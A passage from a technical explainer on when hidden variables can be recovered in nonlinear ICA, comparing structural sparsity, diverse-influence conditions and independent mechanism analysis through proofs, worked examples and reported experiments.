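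The zeros must hold for all values of the latents. Two balls on separate tracks meet this condition, but two balls that move over the same table do not. Each ball changes only a few pixels in any one picture, but across all its positions it affects every pixel.

### How mixing fills in zeros

Both models produce the same observations, so the chain rule gives

Ĵ(ŝ) = J(s) · ∂s/∂ŝ.

The nonzero entries in row j of ∂s/∂ŝ show which learned latents true latent j depends on. If observation i depends on true latent j, and true latent j depends on learned latent k, then changing learned latent k changes observation i unless its effects through different true latents cancel. The second assumption rules out such cancellation.

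The rest of the proof follows the one for mechanism sparsity, with observations in place of actions, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. If we number the learned latents to match the true ones, every entry that is nonzero in the true Jacobian is also nonzero in the learned one. The learned Jacobian has no more nonzero entries than the true one, so both have zeros in the same places.

If true latent 1 also depended on learned latent 2, every observation that responds to true latent 1 would also respond to learned latent 2 and, since the patterns match, to true latent 2. Structural sparsity does not allow every observation that responds to one latent to also respond to another.

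### Two small patterns

Suppose three observations depend on latents {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. The first and third observations share only latent 1, the first and second share only latent 2, and the second and third share only latent 3, so structural sparsity holds even though no observation depends on one latent alone. If latents 1 and 2 are rotated into each other and nothing cancels, both new latents affect all three observations, and the number of nonzero entries rises from six to eight.

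This pattern does not satisfy an older condition, which requires anchor features. Moran and colleagues (2021) built a sparse variational autoencoder, in which each observation depends on a small subset of the latents, and proved that its latents are identifiable under this condition. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the condition as requiring every latent to have at least two observations that depend on it alone. Moran and colleagues report that their model found meaningful latents in simulated and real data and reconstructed held-out data better than related methods. Anchor features are easy to explain to a domain expert, who may know of a gene that responds to only one process, but they are a much stronger requirement than structural sparsity.

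In the second pattern, one observation responds to latent 1 and the other to both latents. Latent 2 affects only the second observation, which also responds to latent 1, so structural sparsity fails for latent 2. A linear example with standard Gaussian latents shows the consequence:

x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂.

Turn the latents by 45 degrees, so that y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The same observations are now

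x₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/√2 and x₂ = √2 y₁.

Both models have independent Gaussian latents, fit the data perfectly and have three nonzero entries. Counting zeros can't choose between them.

### A spurious solution that is just as sparse

The first pattern has a similar problem, although it satisfies structural sparsity. Darmois's construction, applied to x₁, x₂ and x₃ in turn, yields independent latents, each computed from one more observation than the last. In the corresponding decoder, the first observation depends on one latent, the second on two and the third on three, for a total of six nonzero entries, the same number as in the true model. Yet the first Darmois latent is a rescaled x₁, which mixes true latents 1 and 2.

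With four latents, the wrong model can even have fewer nonzero Jacobian entries than the true one. If each observation depends on all latents but one, and each leaves out a different latent, structural sparsity holds and the true Jacobian has 12 nonzero entries. The Jacobian from Darmois's construction has at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

The theorem still holds because its second assumption excludes these solutions. In the three-latent example, x₁ depends on two true latents but only one Darmois latent. No constant matrix T can meet the assumption here, because such a T would make both true latents depend only on that one Darmois latent, which is impossible if the map between the two sets of latents is invertible.

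Zheng and colleagues say the second assumption rules out special parameter values and almost always holds with enough data. That description fits the first half of the assumption, which concerns only the true mixing function. The second half also concerns the learned model, and it fails for a spurious solution that anyone can construct from smooth data. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the sparsest model with independent latents is the true one. Practitioners also can't check the assumption for a learned model, because that requires the true Jacobian.

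For linear mixing of Gaussian latents, Zheng and colleagues give a stricter condition that accounts for cancellation. For every group of at least two latents, the number of observations that respond to any of them, minus the rank of the part of the table where their footprints overlap, must exceed the size of each footprint in the group. The rank is the largest number of observations in which a weighted sum of the latents' effects could cancel. In one of their examples, the group reaches seven observations and the overlap has rank two, which leaves five, more than the four observations in the first latent's footprint. The three-latent pattern fails this test because latents 1 and 2 together reach three observations and their effects could cancel in one, which leaves two, no more than a footprint of two.

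### More observations than latents

Having more observed variables than latent ones, as in an image, helps. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) proves the corresponding theorem for this case. The theorem keeps structural sparsity and the assumption about T, and requires the mixing function to be one-to-one, with a Jacobian of full column rank.

Extra observations make structural sparsity easier to satisfy. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each entry of the Jacobian is zero. With m observations, the chance that a given latent's footprint lies inside another's is (3/4)ᵐ. Ten latents form 90 ordered pairs, so the expected number of violations is about five with ten observations, 0.3 with 20 and less than 0.001 with 40. Zheng and Zhang ran this kind of simulation with 50 random tables per setting. The condition often failed when there were as many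 latents as observations, but the share of tables that met it approached 100% as they added observations.

Darmois's construction also loses its advantage when there are more observations than latents. It can give a triangular pattern to only as many observations as there are latents, and the rest will usually respond to every latent. With ten latents and 40 observations, a half-empty true Jacobian has about 200 nonzero entries, while Darmois's has about 55 + 300 = 355. Other spurious solutions may be sparser, so this comparison doesn't prove that the true solution is the sparsest. Real pixels also have less varied patterns of dependence than coin flips would produce, since neighboring pixels tend to respond to the same latents.

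### Maps that are only partly sparse

If one speaker's voice reaches every microphone, then every microphone that picks up another speaker also picks up that voice. The 2022 theorem then gives no guarantee for any of the speakers. Zheng and Zhang handle such cases with an auxiliary variable, such as the recording session, that changes the distribution of only the latents causing the problem. These latents may depend on each other and affect every observation. The remaining latents must be independent and satisfy structural sparsity among themselves.

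If d latents change across sessions, d + 1 sufficiently different sessions are enough to separate them as a block from the stable ones, given a further condition on how the distributions differ. Sparsity then separates the stable latents from each other. For example, if three of ten latents change, four sessions are enough to recover the other seven individually, but the changing three may stay mixed together. With 2d + 1 = 7 sessions, known groups of changing latents can be separated if the groups are independent of each other within each session, and all three can be separated if the same is true of the individual latents. Without sparsity, ten latents required 21 sessions.

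In these results, each latent is identified using either sparsity or changes in distribution. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Li et al., 2025) uses both for the same latents. Sparse mixing can then make up for having too few environments, and changes between environments can make up for a map that isn't sparse enough.

### Tests on simulations and triangles

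To test the 2022 theorem, Zheng and colleagues trained an invertible neural network on simulated Gaussian latents, with 10,000 samples per data set and ten random seeds. They compared four kinds of mixing function: one with structural sparsity, one with orthogonal influences, one that only preserved volume, and one without these restrictions. The structurally sparse data gave the highest average MCC, which stayed steady as the number of latents grew, while the score on unrestricted data fell. They show these scores only as plots.

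The comparison is weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems. Each setting had its own mixing function, so the sparse data may have been easier to unmix. The theorem also concerns the number of nonzero entries in the decoder's Jacobian, whereas training minimised the sum of absolute values in the Jacobian of the inverse function, from observations to latents. A sparse matrix can have a dense inverse. If the three observations in the first pattern are s₁ + s₂, s₂ + s₃ and s₁ + s₃, the mixing matrix has three zeros but its inverse has none.

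The image test used 25,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, of triangles that varied in rotation, width, height and gray level. Zheng and colleagues changed one learned latent variable at a time and found that four appeared to control these properties. They concluded that their conditions may hold in practice.

But structural sparsity almost certainly fails for these pictures. A pixel can respond to rotation only if the triangle sometimes covers it, and any such pixel also responds to gray level. The same is true of width and height, so gray level affects every pixel that the other three latents affect. The pictures suggest that the method can find sensible latents, but the theorem can't be the reason. Zheng and Zhang later obtained similar pictures for triangles and for handwritten digits, where the learned latents seemed to control properties such as line thickness and slant, though the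 true latents for the digits are unknown.

### Sparse maps and sparse activity

Sparsity can also mean that few latents are active in each sample. A photograph may show three of a thousand possible objects, so the latents for the others are zero. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret language models, rely on this kind of sparsity. Having few active latents doesn't require a sparse map, because an active latent may affect every observation.

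Suppose x = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂, where the directions a₁ and a₂ have no zero entries and only one latent is active in each sample. The data then lie on two lines through the origin, whose directions reveal a₁ and a₂. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees would make both active in every sample. In *A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning*, Xu and colleagues (2024) study data in which each sample carries information about only a subset of the latents, and this subset varies across samples. They prove identifiability for linear mixing, and for piecewise linear mixing if the latents are Gaussian.

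Sparse activity helps identify latents that are often absent, even if each one affects every observation when present, while a sparse map helps when latents are always present but affect different observations, like the positions of the two balls. Sparse activity also requires a meaningful "off" value. Position has none, since a ball at 0 is as present as a ball at 0.5, and moving the origin would change which samples count as sparse. By contrast, any smooth, invertible rescaling of each latent leaves the zeros of the Jacobian in place.

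*Diverse Dictionary Learning* compares two training penalties, one on the absolute values of the latents and the other on the absolute values of the decoder's derivatives. The experiment adds each penalty to three existing methods: FactorVAE, a variational autoencoder; EncDiff, a diffusion model; and DisCo, which uses a generative adversarial network. It trains each model on three standard image datasets with known factors, such as shape, color and viewpoint. The table gives the average DCI disentanglement score over three random seeds. The score is 1 if each learned latent helps to predict only one true factor.

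| Method | Images | No penalty | Penalty on latents | Penalty on Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | Shapes3D | 0.484 | 0.477 | 0.575 |
| FactorVAE | Cars3D | 0.135 | 0.113 | 0.144 |
| FactorVAE | MPI3D | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.384 |
| EncDiff | Shapes3D | 0.901 | 0.891 | 0.947 |
| EncDiff | Cars3D | 0.250 | 0.241 | 0.256 |
| EncDiff | MPI3D | 0.676 | 0.684 | 0.667 |
| DisCo | Shapes3D | 0.710 | 0.707 | 0.712 |
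| DisCo | Cars3D | 0.319 | 0.294 | 0.320 |
| DisCo | MPI3D | 0.306 | 0.314 | 0.324 |

Results on a second metric are similar. Across both metrics, the Jacobian penalty beat the latent penalty in 17 of 18 comparisons and beat no penalty in 16. The latent penalty beat no penalty in only six. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds, so their consistent direction is more informative than any single row. The result also fits the data, since every object in these collections has a color, a size and an orientation, and there is little reason to expect latents that are usually off.

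### Diverse influence instead of zeros

Requiring some influences to be exactly zero is a strong assumption for a complicated system. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) replaces it with a condition on the sizes and signs of the influences. Under this condition, every latent can influence every observation, and the latents can depend on each other.

With two latents, each row of the Jacobian is a point in the plane whose coordinates measure how strongly each latent affects one observation. If we rescale the latents so that the absolute values in every row sum to at most 1, all the points lie in a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The sufficiently diverse influence condition requires the points to spread out enough that the polygon around them contains the largest circle that fits inside the diamond. The polygon's edges may touch this circle only where the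 diamond does. This must hold at every value of the latents, though the scaling can differ between values.

Eight observations with the rows (±0.9, ±0.1) and (±0.1, ±0.9), in all combinations of signs, satisfy this condition even though no entry is zero. In general, each latent must strongly increase one observation and strongly decrease another, so there must be at least twice as many observations as latents.

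The learner fits the data while maximizing the volume spanned by the Jacobian's columns, measured by log det(JᵀJ). A cap on the sum of absolute values in each row keeps the volume bounded. In the example, rotating the latents by 45 degrees changes the row (0.9, 0.1) to about (0.57, 0.71), whose sum is 1.27. To meet a cap of 1, the learner must shrink both columns by a factor of 1.27, which reduces the area they span by a factor of 1.62.

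In general, any remixing that stays within the cap must keep the transformed circle inside the diamond. No ellipse inside the diamond is larger than the original circle, so remixing can't increase the volume. Only swapping latents or reversing their signs keeps the volume the same.

Nguyen and Fu tested the method on three kinds of simulated mixture, two of which they designed to satisfy the condition approximately. With five latents and 60 observations, the method's MCC was 0.93 on all three. A penalty encouraging a sparse Jacobian scored between 0.71 and 0.78, and a penalty based on independent mechanism analysis scored between 0.72 and 0.80. They tuned every method on validation data with known latents, which a real application wouldn't have.

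The advantage depended on having many observations. For three latents, Nguyen and Fu also measured R², the share of each latent's variance that its recovered counterpart explains. With 40 observations, the new method scored 0.90 and the sparse method 0.80. With 10, the scores were 0.71 and 0.75, and with 5, they were 0.64 and 0.78.

In a more realistic test, a biological simulator generated the activity of 178 mouse genes from five regulators, using a published network of regulatory links. Nguyen and Fu could not control whether their condition held, but their method reached an MCC close to 1, compared with 0.66 for the sparse penalty and 0.57 for a plain autoencoder. Regulators activate some genes and repress others, which is the kind of diversity the method requires.

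A weakness of the condition is that it depends on units. Measuring one gene on a scale ten times finer multiplies its row by ten, and the other rows may then no longer spread out far enough. Structural sparsity does not have this problem, because changing units does not change which entries are zero.

### Nested footprints and recovery without a decoder

If the two-ball scene also has a lamp of varying brightness, every pixel responds to the lamp. Its footprint therefore contains those of both balls, and structural sparsity fails for the balls. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* uses a weaker condition that allows this pattern, because the lamp affects both tracks while each ball affects only one. Even when some latents can't be recovered individually, its theory separates groups of latents by which observations depend on them.

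Part of the theorem's proof needs independent latents, although the theorem doesn't list this as an assumption. If brightness and position are allowed to be dependent, one can add any function of brightness to the red ball's position and have the decoder subtract it. The pattern of zeros stays the same, but the learned position now also encodes the lamp's brightness. Independence rules this out, because the altered position would depend on brightness. The theory also keeps an assumption about T, which has the problem described above.

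Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, avoid that problem by starting from a representation that is already correct up to a rotation. Their starting point is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, a network that predicts the representation of the next observation and has no decoder to reconstruct the observation itself. A version called LeJEPA also forces the representation to be standard Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, the best such representation is a rotation of the true latents. The true latents must be independent standard Gaussians, and each must keep the same fraction ρ of its value from one step to the next:

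z⁺ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise. Since ρ is the same for every latent, the time order can't tell them apart, and the rotation remains unknown.

DSReg then searches for the rotation that gives the fewest nonzero derivatives of the observations with respect to the latents. It recovers every latent up to order and sign if no two footprints are identical and no weighted sum of an observation's nonzero derivatives is zero everywhere. Nested footprints are allowed, so the lamp is not a problem. The second requirement now depends only on the true mixing function, because the rotation can't vary with the latents as Darmois's construction does. This requirement still excludes linear maps in which an observation depends on several latents, such as the Gaussian example with x₂ = s₁ + s₂.

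In practice, the method estimates the derivatives by fitting small linear regressions around many sample points. This uses the observations, but the method never trains a network to reconstruct them. It also minimizes the sum of the entries' absolute values instead of the number of nonzero entries, which can in principle lead to a different rotation.

In simulations with nested footprints, *DSReg* reports almost perfect recovery at every number of latents tested, while the representation still mixed the latents before the rotation. When two latents had identical footprints, the method recovered the pair but couldn't separate the two, as the theory predicts. With encoders trained on rendered images, the method did as well as a rotation fitted using the true latents. Recovery was less complete on a dataset of simple shapes where the starting representation was only partly correct, because a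 rotation can't fix its other errors. All of these tests used simulated or rendered data.

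## What does independent mechanism analysis assume, and what does it rule out?

Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) assumes that each latent changes the observations in a direction at right angles to all the others. The two-ball pictures satisfy this because the balls change different pixels. IMA can also hold when every latent affects every observation. For example, the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, although neither contains a zero. Gresele and colleagues based the assumption on a principle that researchers use to tell causes from effects.

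### Parts that carry no information about each other

The principle of independent causal mechanisms holds that a causal process consists of separate parts that neither inform nor influence one another. At a party, for example, the guests' voices are the cause, and the room's acoustics and microphone placement turn them into recordings. Knowing what the guests say doesn't help anyone guess where the microphones are. This independence isn't statistical, because there is only one room with one arrangement of microphones, so there is no sample from which to calculate a correlation.

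Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf gave the principle an algorithmic form in 2010. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Two parts A and B are independent in this sense if describing them together saves almost nothing:

K(A, B) ≈ K(A) + K(B).

If someone had placed the microphones to suit a particular conversation, describing the conversation would help specify the placement, so a joint description would be shorter than two separate ones. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity (K) in general, so researchers have to use substitutes.

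Information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) is the substitute closest to the problem of hidden variables. It applies when an effect is an invertible function f of a cause c, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The criterion is

∫ log |det J(c)| p(c) dc − ∫ log |det J(c)| dc,

where J is the Jacobian of f and p is the density of the cause. It is zero when the cause is no more common where the function is steep than where it is flat. Suppose c is uniform and the effect is e = c². The two integrals are then equal, and the criterion is 0. In the reverse direction, from e to c = √e, small values of e are the most common and the square root is also steepest there, so the criterion is 0.5. A researcher who observes both variables would conclude that c causes e.

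This criterion works only if the researcher observes the cause. When the causes are latents, a model can transform each one to have a uniform distribution, which makes the two integrals equal whatever the function is. The Darmois construction produces uniform latents directly, so its entangled solution satisfies the criterion perfectly. Gresele and colleagues point out that a related criterion for linear functions has a similar weakness, because whitening the data is enough to satisfy it.

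### From separate mechanisms to orthogonal columns

Gresele and colleagues compare the parts of the mixing function with each other, whereas IGCI compares the mixing function with the distribution of the latents. At the party, each guest's effect on the recordings depends on where that guest stands. Gresele and colleagues assume that nobody has tuned the guests' positions to the acoustics, the microphones or each other.

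The columns of the Jacobian, one for each voice, span a box with slanted sides, whose volume is |det J|. If the columns are orthogonal, the sides are upright and the volume is the product of the columns' lengths. The IMA principle requires this at every value of the latents:

log |det J(s)| = Σ log ‖∂f/∂sᵢ(s)‖.

A concert hall violates the principle because its designers shape the room so that every singer sounds much the same from every seat, which makes the columns nearly parallel. A party would also violate it if the first microphone picked up only the first guest, the second picked up the first two, and so on. The decoder in a Darmois solution has this triangular pattern.

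IMA and structural sparsity overlap, but neither implies the other. The scene with two balls and a lamp violates structural sparsity but can satisfy IMA. Brightening the lamp changes each pixel in proportion to its value, while moving a ball brightens some pixels and darkens others. If the ball moves over a plain background without changing shape, these effects cancel in the dot product of the lamp's and the ball's columns of the Jacobian, so the columns are orthogonal, as IMA requires. Two balls that roll over the same table also violate structural sparsity, but they violate IMA only in pictures where they touch or overlap. Conversely, the observations s₁ + s₂, s₂ + s₃ and s₁ + s₃ satisfy structural sparsity, but they violate IMA because the angle between any two columns of their Jacobian is 60 degrees.

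### The IMA contrast

The IMA contrast measures how far a model is from satisfying the principle. At a single value of the latents it is

c(s) = Σ log ‖∂f/∂sᵢ(s)‖ − log |det J(s)|.

The slanted box never has more volume than the upright one, so the contrast is never negative, and it is zero only if all the columns are orthogonal. Averaging the contrast over the distribution of the latents gives a single number for the whole model.

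For example, the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) have lengths 1 and √2, and the determinant is 1, so the contrast is log √2, or about 0.35. For two latents and two observations, the contrast equals −log sin θ, where θ is the angle between the columns. It is 0.02 at 80 degrees and 1.75 at 10 degrees.

Polar coordinates are strongly nonlinear and still have a contrast of zero. If the latents are a radius r and an angle θ, and the observations are r cos θ and r sin θ, the columns are

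(cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ).

Their lengths are 1 and r, and the determinant is r, so the contrast is log 1 + log r − log r = 0.

Reordering the latents or stretching each one separately, even unevenly, does not change the contrast, because stretching a latent changes the length of its column of the Jacobian but not the direction. These are exactly the changes that no method can detect. Gresele and colleagues note that the same condition on the rows of the Jacobian would lack this property. Rotating the space of observations also leaves the contrast unchanged.

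Changing the units of a single observation does affect the contrast, though. Suppose the columns are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and an engineer doubles the volume of the first microphone. The columns become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the contrast rises from 0 to log(5/4), or 0.22, even though the voices and the room haven't changed. IMA is therefore easiest to defend when all the observations have a natural common scale, as pixels do, and harder when they include different kinds of quantities, such as temperatures and prices.

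### How strong is the argument from random directions?

To connect the principle of independent causal mechanisms to orthogonality, Gresele and colleagues suppose that the direction of each latent's influence is independent of the others, with all directions equally likely. In a space with many dimensions, two such directions are usually almost orthogonal. The cosine of the angle between them has a typical size of 1/√m for m observed variables, so with 1,000 pixels the angle is typically within about two degrees of a right angle.

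With few observations the argument has little force. For two microphones every angle is equally likely, and only one pair of directions in nine comes within 10 degrees of a right angle. It is also not enough for the number of observations to be large. It must be large compared with the number of latents, as the average contrast of randomly chosen directions shows:

| Latents | Observations | Average contrast |
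|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

With ten latents and ten observations, each pair of columns may be fairly close to orthogonal, but the full set of ten is not, because each added column has fewer dimensions left that are orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The original theory assumes equal numbers of latents and observations, where the argument from random directions is weakest.

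Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023) extend the theory to data with more observed variables than latents, such as images, in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*. They assume that the observations lie exactly on a surface with as many dimensions as there are latents. Because the Jacobian is no longer square, it has no determinant, so they replace log |det J| with ½ log det(JᵀJ), the log of the volume that the columns span within the surface.

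They also turned the argument about random directions into a theorem. For d latents, m observations and any δ > 0, the contrast is at most δ with a probability of at least

1 − exp(2 log d − κ(m − 1)δ²/d²),

where κ is a positive constant. The theorem assumes that m is much larger than d, and the bound itself is useful only for a very large m. With ten latents and δ = 0.1, it guarantees nothing until m exceeds about 46,000/κ. The averages in the table suggest that typical contrasts are small well before that.

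The theorem covers linear functions and one kind of nonlinear function. Ghosh and colleagues build the nonlinear kind by drawing a path for each latent that changes direction at random at regular intervals, smoothing the corners and adding the paths together. Because the paths are added, the effect of one latent never depends on the value of another, so the theorem would not cover a lamp that makes the ball's movements more visible.

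The premise is also debatable, since neighboring pixels tend to change together and real influences therefore rarely point in all directions with equal probability. Two latents that both brighten the whole picture, such as a lamp and the camera's exposure, would have nearly parallel columns no matter how many pixels the picture had.

### Two kinds of spurious solution that IMA excludes

Gresele and colleagues proved two theorems, one for each of the standard ways to construct spurious solutions. The first says that every Darmois solution has a positive contrast if at least two of the observations depend on each other. The proof is short:

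1. Because of its staircase pattern, the decoder's Jacobian is triangular: all entries on one side of the diagonal are zero.
2. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. Each column is at least as long as its diagonal entry, and longer if it has any other nonzero entry.
3. The contrast can therefore be zero only if the decoder's Jacobian is diagonal, so that each observation depends on a single Darmois latent.
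4. The Darmois latents are independent, so the observations would be independent too, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem doesn't restrict the true mixing function beyond requiring it to be smooth and invertible. If the true model satisfies IMA, its contrast is zero, and a learner can reject every Darmois solution.

Polar coordinates show why the observations must be dependent. If the angle is uniform and the radius has a suitable distribution, the horizontal and vertical positions are independent Gaussians. The positions are then also independent latents with zero contrast, so the learner can't distinguish them from the radius and angle.

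The second theorem, on the rotated-Gaussian construction, requires the true mixing function to be conformal, meaning that at each point it stretches all directions equally and so preserves angles. At least one latent must be non-Gaussian, and the rotation must not turn that latent's axis into another axis. Under these conditions, the scrambled model has a positive contrast.

In the two-ball example, the contrast comes from stretching the two positions unequally when converting them to Gaussians. Suppose the positions are uniform and moving either ball changes the picture by the same amount everywhere. When the red ball is at 0.9 and the blue ball is at 0.5, the conversion stretches the red position much more than the blue one. After a 45-degree rotation, the columns of the scrambled decoder are no longer orthogonal but meet at about 47 degrees, which gives a contrast of 0.30. When both balls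 are at 0.5, the stretching is equal and the contrast is 0. The scrambled decoder's average contrast over all pictures is about 0.31, while the true model's is 0.

Conformal functions are only a small subset of those that satisfy IMA. Polar coordinates, for instance, satisfy IMA but are not conformal, because the columns of their Jacobian differ in length. The theorem does not hold without conformality. If the true mixing function converted each uniform position to a Gaussian observation, rotating those observations would leave the columns orthogonal, so the contrast would be zero for the scrambled model too.

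Ghosh and colleagues proved versions of both theorems for cases with more observations than latents, but both times they assumed that the mixing function is conformal. The Darmois construction doesn't apply directly here because it would return as many latents as observations, so they consider solutions that first rotate the true latents and then apply the construction to the result. Ruling out these two families does not rule out every spurious solution, and neither paper proves that IMA identifies the latents in general.

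### Tests with known latents

Gresele and colleagues tested the theorems on simulated data with uniform latents. Most of their mixing functions were random Möbius transformations, which are conformal. To find the Darmois solution for each data set, they trained a normalizing flow constrained to have a triangular Jacobian. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that gives the probability of each observation.

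For 1,000 random mixing functions with two latents, every learned Darmois solution had a contrast clearly above zero. The same was true for 50 mixing functions in each of two, three, five and ten dimensions, and the average contrast generally rose with the number of dimensions. In 50 further tests with randomly shifted and scaled polar coordinates, the smallest contrast was 0.01. The gap between true and spurious solutions can therefore be so small that a learner with limited data might miss it.

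They also tried mixing functions that violate IMA, namely random neural networks with two, three or four layers and five latents. The true model's contrast grew with the number of layers, but the Darmois solution's was typically still higher. A preference for low contrast can therefore favor the true model over the Darmois solution even when the true contrast isn't zero. Sliwa, Ghosh and colleagues studied such violations more systematically in *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022). According to Ghosh and colleagues, IMA still recovered the latents when the violations were mild.

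Rejecting a known wrong solution is easier than finding the right one. For the harder task, Gresele and colleagues trained normalizing flows without the triangular restriction to maximise

average log-likelihood − λ × contrast.

They trained 50 models on data with five latents and 50 on data with seven for each of three values of λ (0, 0.5 and 1). Most models fitted the data well, whatever the value of λ. The MCC, which they show only in plots, was higher with the penalty than without it in both settings and differed little between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.

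The flows with the penalty had a higher median MCC than FastICA, a standard method for linear mixing. Without the penalty, the flows did consistently worse than FastICA, even though the mixing was nonlinear. Flexibility alone made recovery worse because a flexible model can settle on any of the many spurious solutions. All of these training runs used data that satisfied IMA exactly.

### Why variational autoencoders favor orthogonal columns

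Variational autoencoders sometimes recover the true latents of simple images, although they are not explicitly designed to. In *Embrace the Gap*, Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) traced this to a simplification in the encoder.

For each picture, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over the latents that could have produced it. To keep training simple, most designs treat the errors in different latents as independent, so the plausible values form an ellipse whose axes line up with the latents. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The gap between the bound and the log-likelihood depends on how well this Gaussian matches the distribution over latents that the decoder implies.

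When the decoder adds little noise, with variance 1/γ², the implied distribution is roughly Gaussian with covariance matrix (JᵀJ)⁻¹/γ². This matrix is diagonal exactly when the columns of J are orthogonal. If the columns overlap, as (1, 0) and (1, 1) do, an error in one latent can partly make up for an error in the other, and the plausible values form a tilted ellipse. The encoder can only approximate it with an upright one. The best approximation leaves a gap of

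½ [Σ log (JᵀJ)ᵢᵢ − log det(JᵀJ)],

which is the IMA contrast. As the noise shrinks, training therefore maximises the log-likelihood minus the contrast, the same objective as in the experiments above with λ = 1. A decoder with columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) everywhere loses 0.35 per picture compared with an equally good decoder whose columns are orthogonal.

The proof assumes equal numbers of latent and observed variables, an invertible decoder, and an encoder flexible enough to find the best approximation for every picture. Practitioners can't easily tell when the noise is small enough for the limit to apply, and very small noise can make training harder.

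Reizinger and colleagues tested the prediction by fixing a decoder that violated IMA and training only the encoder. As they reduced the noise, the training objective approached the log-likelihood minus the contrast rather than the log-likelihood. With three latents and conformal mixing, less noise led to a lower contrast and a higher MCC. When they added a linear distortion that violated IMA, the MCC fell.

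They also trained an autoencoder on images of a simple shape that varied in position, size and color. In the best model, the correlations between true and recovered latents were 0.996 for horizontal position, 0.989 for vertical position, 0.933 for size and 0.989 for color. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was high when the IMA contrast was low. But they chose these four properties because earlier work suggested that such images roughly satisfy IMA, and they left out shape and rotation, which can cause problems. They suspect that the data sets on which Locatello and colleagues obtained erratic results did not satisfy IMA.

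### Removing the preference

If this explanation is right, an encoder that can represent tilted ellipses should lose the preference for orthogonal columns and separate the latents less well. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) tested this in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They started from the β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable weight on the term that keeps the encoder's output close to a standard Gaussian. They replaced the encoder's simple Gaussian with a normalizing flow, which can represent much more complicated distributions, and kept the rest of the architecture and the training procedure the same.

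They trained both versions on dSprites, a collection of simple two-dimensional shapes, and on 3DShapes (also called Shapes3D). The table gives averages over ten random seeds. MIG and SAP, like DCI, are higher when each latent corresponds to a single true factor. The last two scores measure how accurately a simple classifier predicts from the latents which factor the experimenter held fixed.

| Images | Score | Simple Gaussian | Flexible distribution |
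|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DCI disentanglement | 0.188 | 0.098 |
| dSprites | MIG | 0.107 | 0.044 |
| dSprites | SAP | 0.047 | 0.020 |
| dSprites | β-VAE score | 0.824 | 0.733 |
| dSprites | FactorVAE score | 0.652 | 0.602 |
| 3DShapes | DCI disentanglement | 0.535 | 0.184 |
| 3DShapes | MIG | 0.228 | 0.062 |
| 3DShapes | SAP | 0.066 | 0.027 |
| 3DShapes | β-VAE score | 0.968 | 0.803 |
| 3DShapes | FactorVAE score | 0.839 | 0.714 |

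All ten scores fell. Some of the drops are small compared with the variation between seeds. For example, the FactorVAE score on dSprites fell by 0.05, where the standard deviation is about 0.10. DCI disentanglement on 3DShapes fell the most, to about a third of its former value.

This is good evidence against the common view that variational autoencoders separate latents simply because they assume independent latents. Both versions make that assumption, and the flexible one should be better able to satisfy it. Simon and colleagues add that ordinary normalizing flows also assume independent latents but generally leave them entangled. However, the replacement removed the preference and also made the encoder more complicated, so other effects on training may have contributed. Measuring the IMA contrast of both decoders would be a more direct check.

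### The contrast as a penalty on photographs

Calculating the contrast exactly is slow for images because the computation grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, estimate it from random samples. With this estimate, training takes about 2.5 times as much computation as training an ordinary normalizing flow. They applied the method to face photographs with 2,352 and 12,288 pixel values.

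Their models have as many latents as pixel values, so the argument from random directions gives no reason to expect orthogonal columns. They instead justify the penalty through principal component analysis, which is the best solution for a linear decoder. It describes data by uncorrelated, orthogonal directions and ranks them by how much the data vary along each. With a nonlinear decoder, the penalty extends this to curved coordinates, and the method ranks the latents by how much the images vary along them.

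Up to 150 latents reappeared across training runs with different random starting points, compared with at most 16 for versions of the β-VAE and none for ordinary flows. Some controlled a head's pose, while others affected only a small area, such as the eyes. The most local one changed 3% of the pixels, although the training objective didn't reward sparsity. The result shows that the penalty makes the representation reproducible, but it doesn't show that these latents produced the images, because nobody knows the true latents of a photograph.

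Galperin and Köthe conjecture that models with independent latents and exactly orthogonal columns can't represent every distribution of data, so they penalise the contrast instead of forcing it to zero. If they are right, some data sets would be incompatible with IMA, and a poor fit could show that the assumption is false. Assuming only that the latents are independent can't be tested this way, because the Darmois construction can satisfy that assumption for any smooth data.

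## Do orthogonal influences determine the hidden variables uniquely?

Independent mechanism analysis rules out two ways of constructing spurious solutions, but other ways might still work, and a proof of uniqueness has to rule out every spurious solution.

Let f and g be any two models with orthogonal columns that fit the data equally well, and let h be the function that turns the latents of g into those of f. If a Jacobian has orthogonal columns, it is a product QD, where Q contains the directions of the columns and the diagonal matrix D contains their lengths. As Simon and colleagues show, the Jacobian of h is then

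D_f⁻¹ R D_g, where R = Q_fᵀ Q_g.

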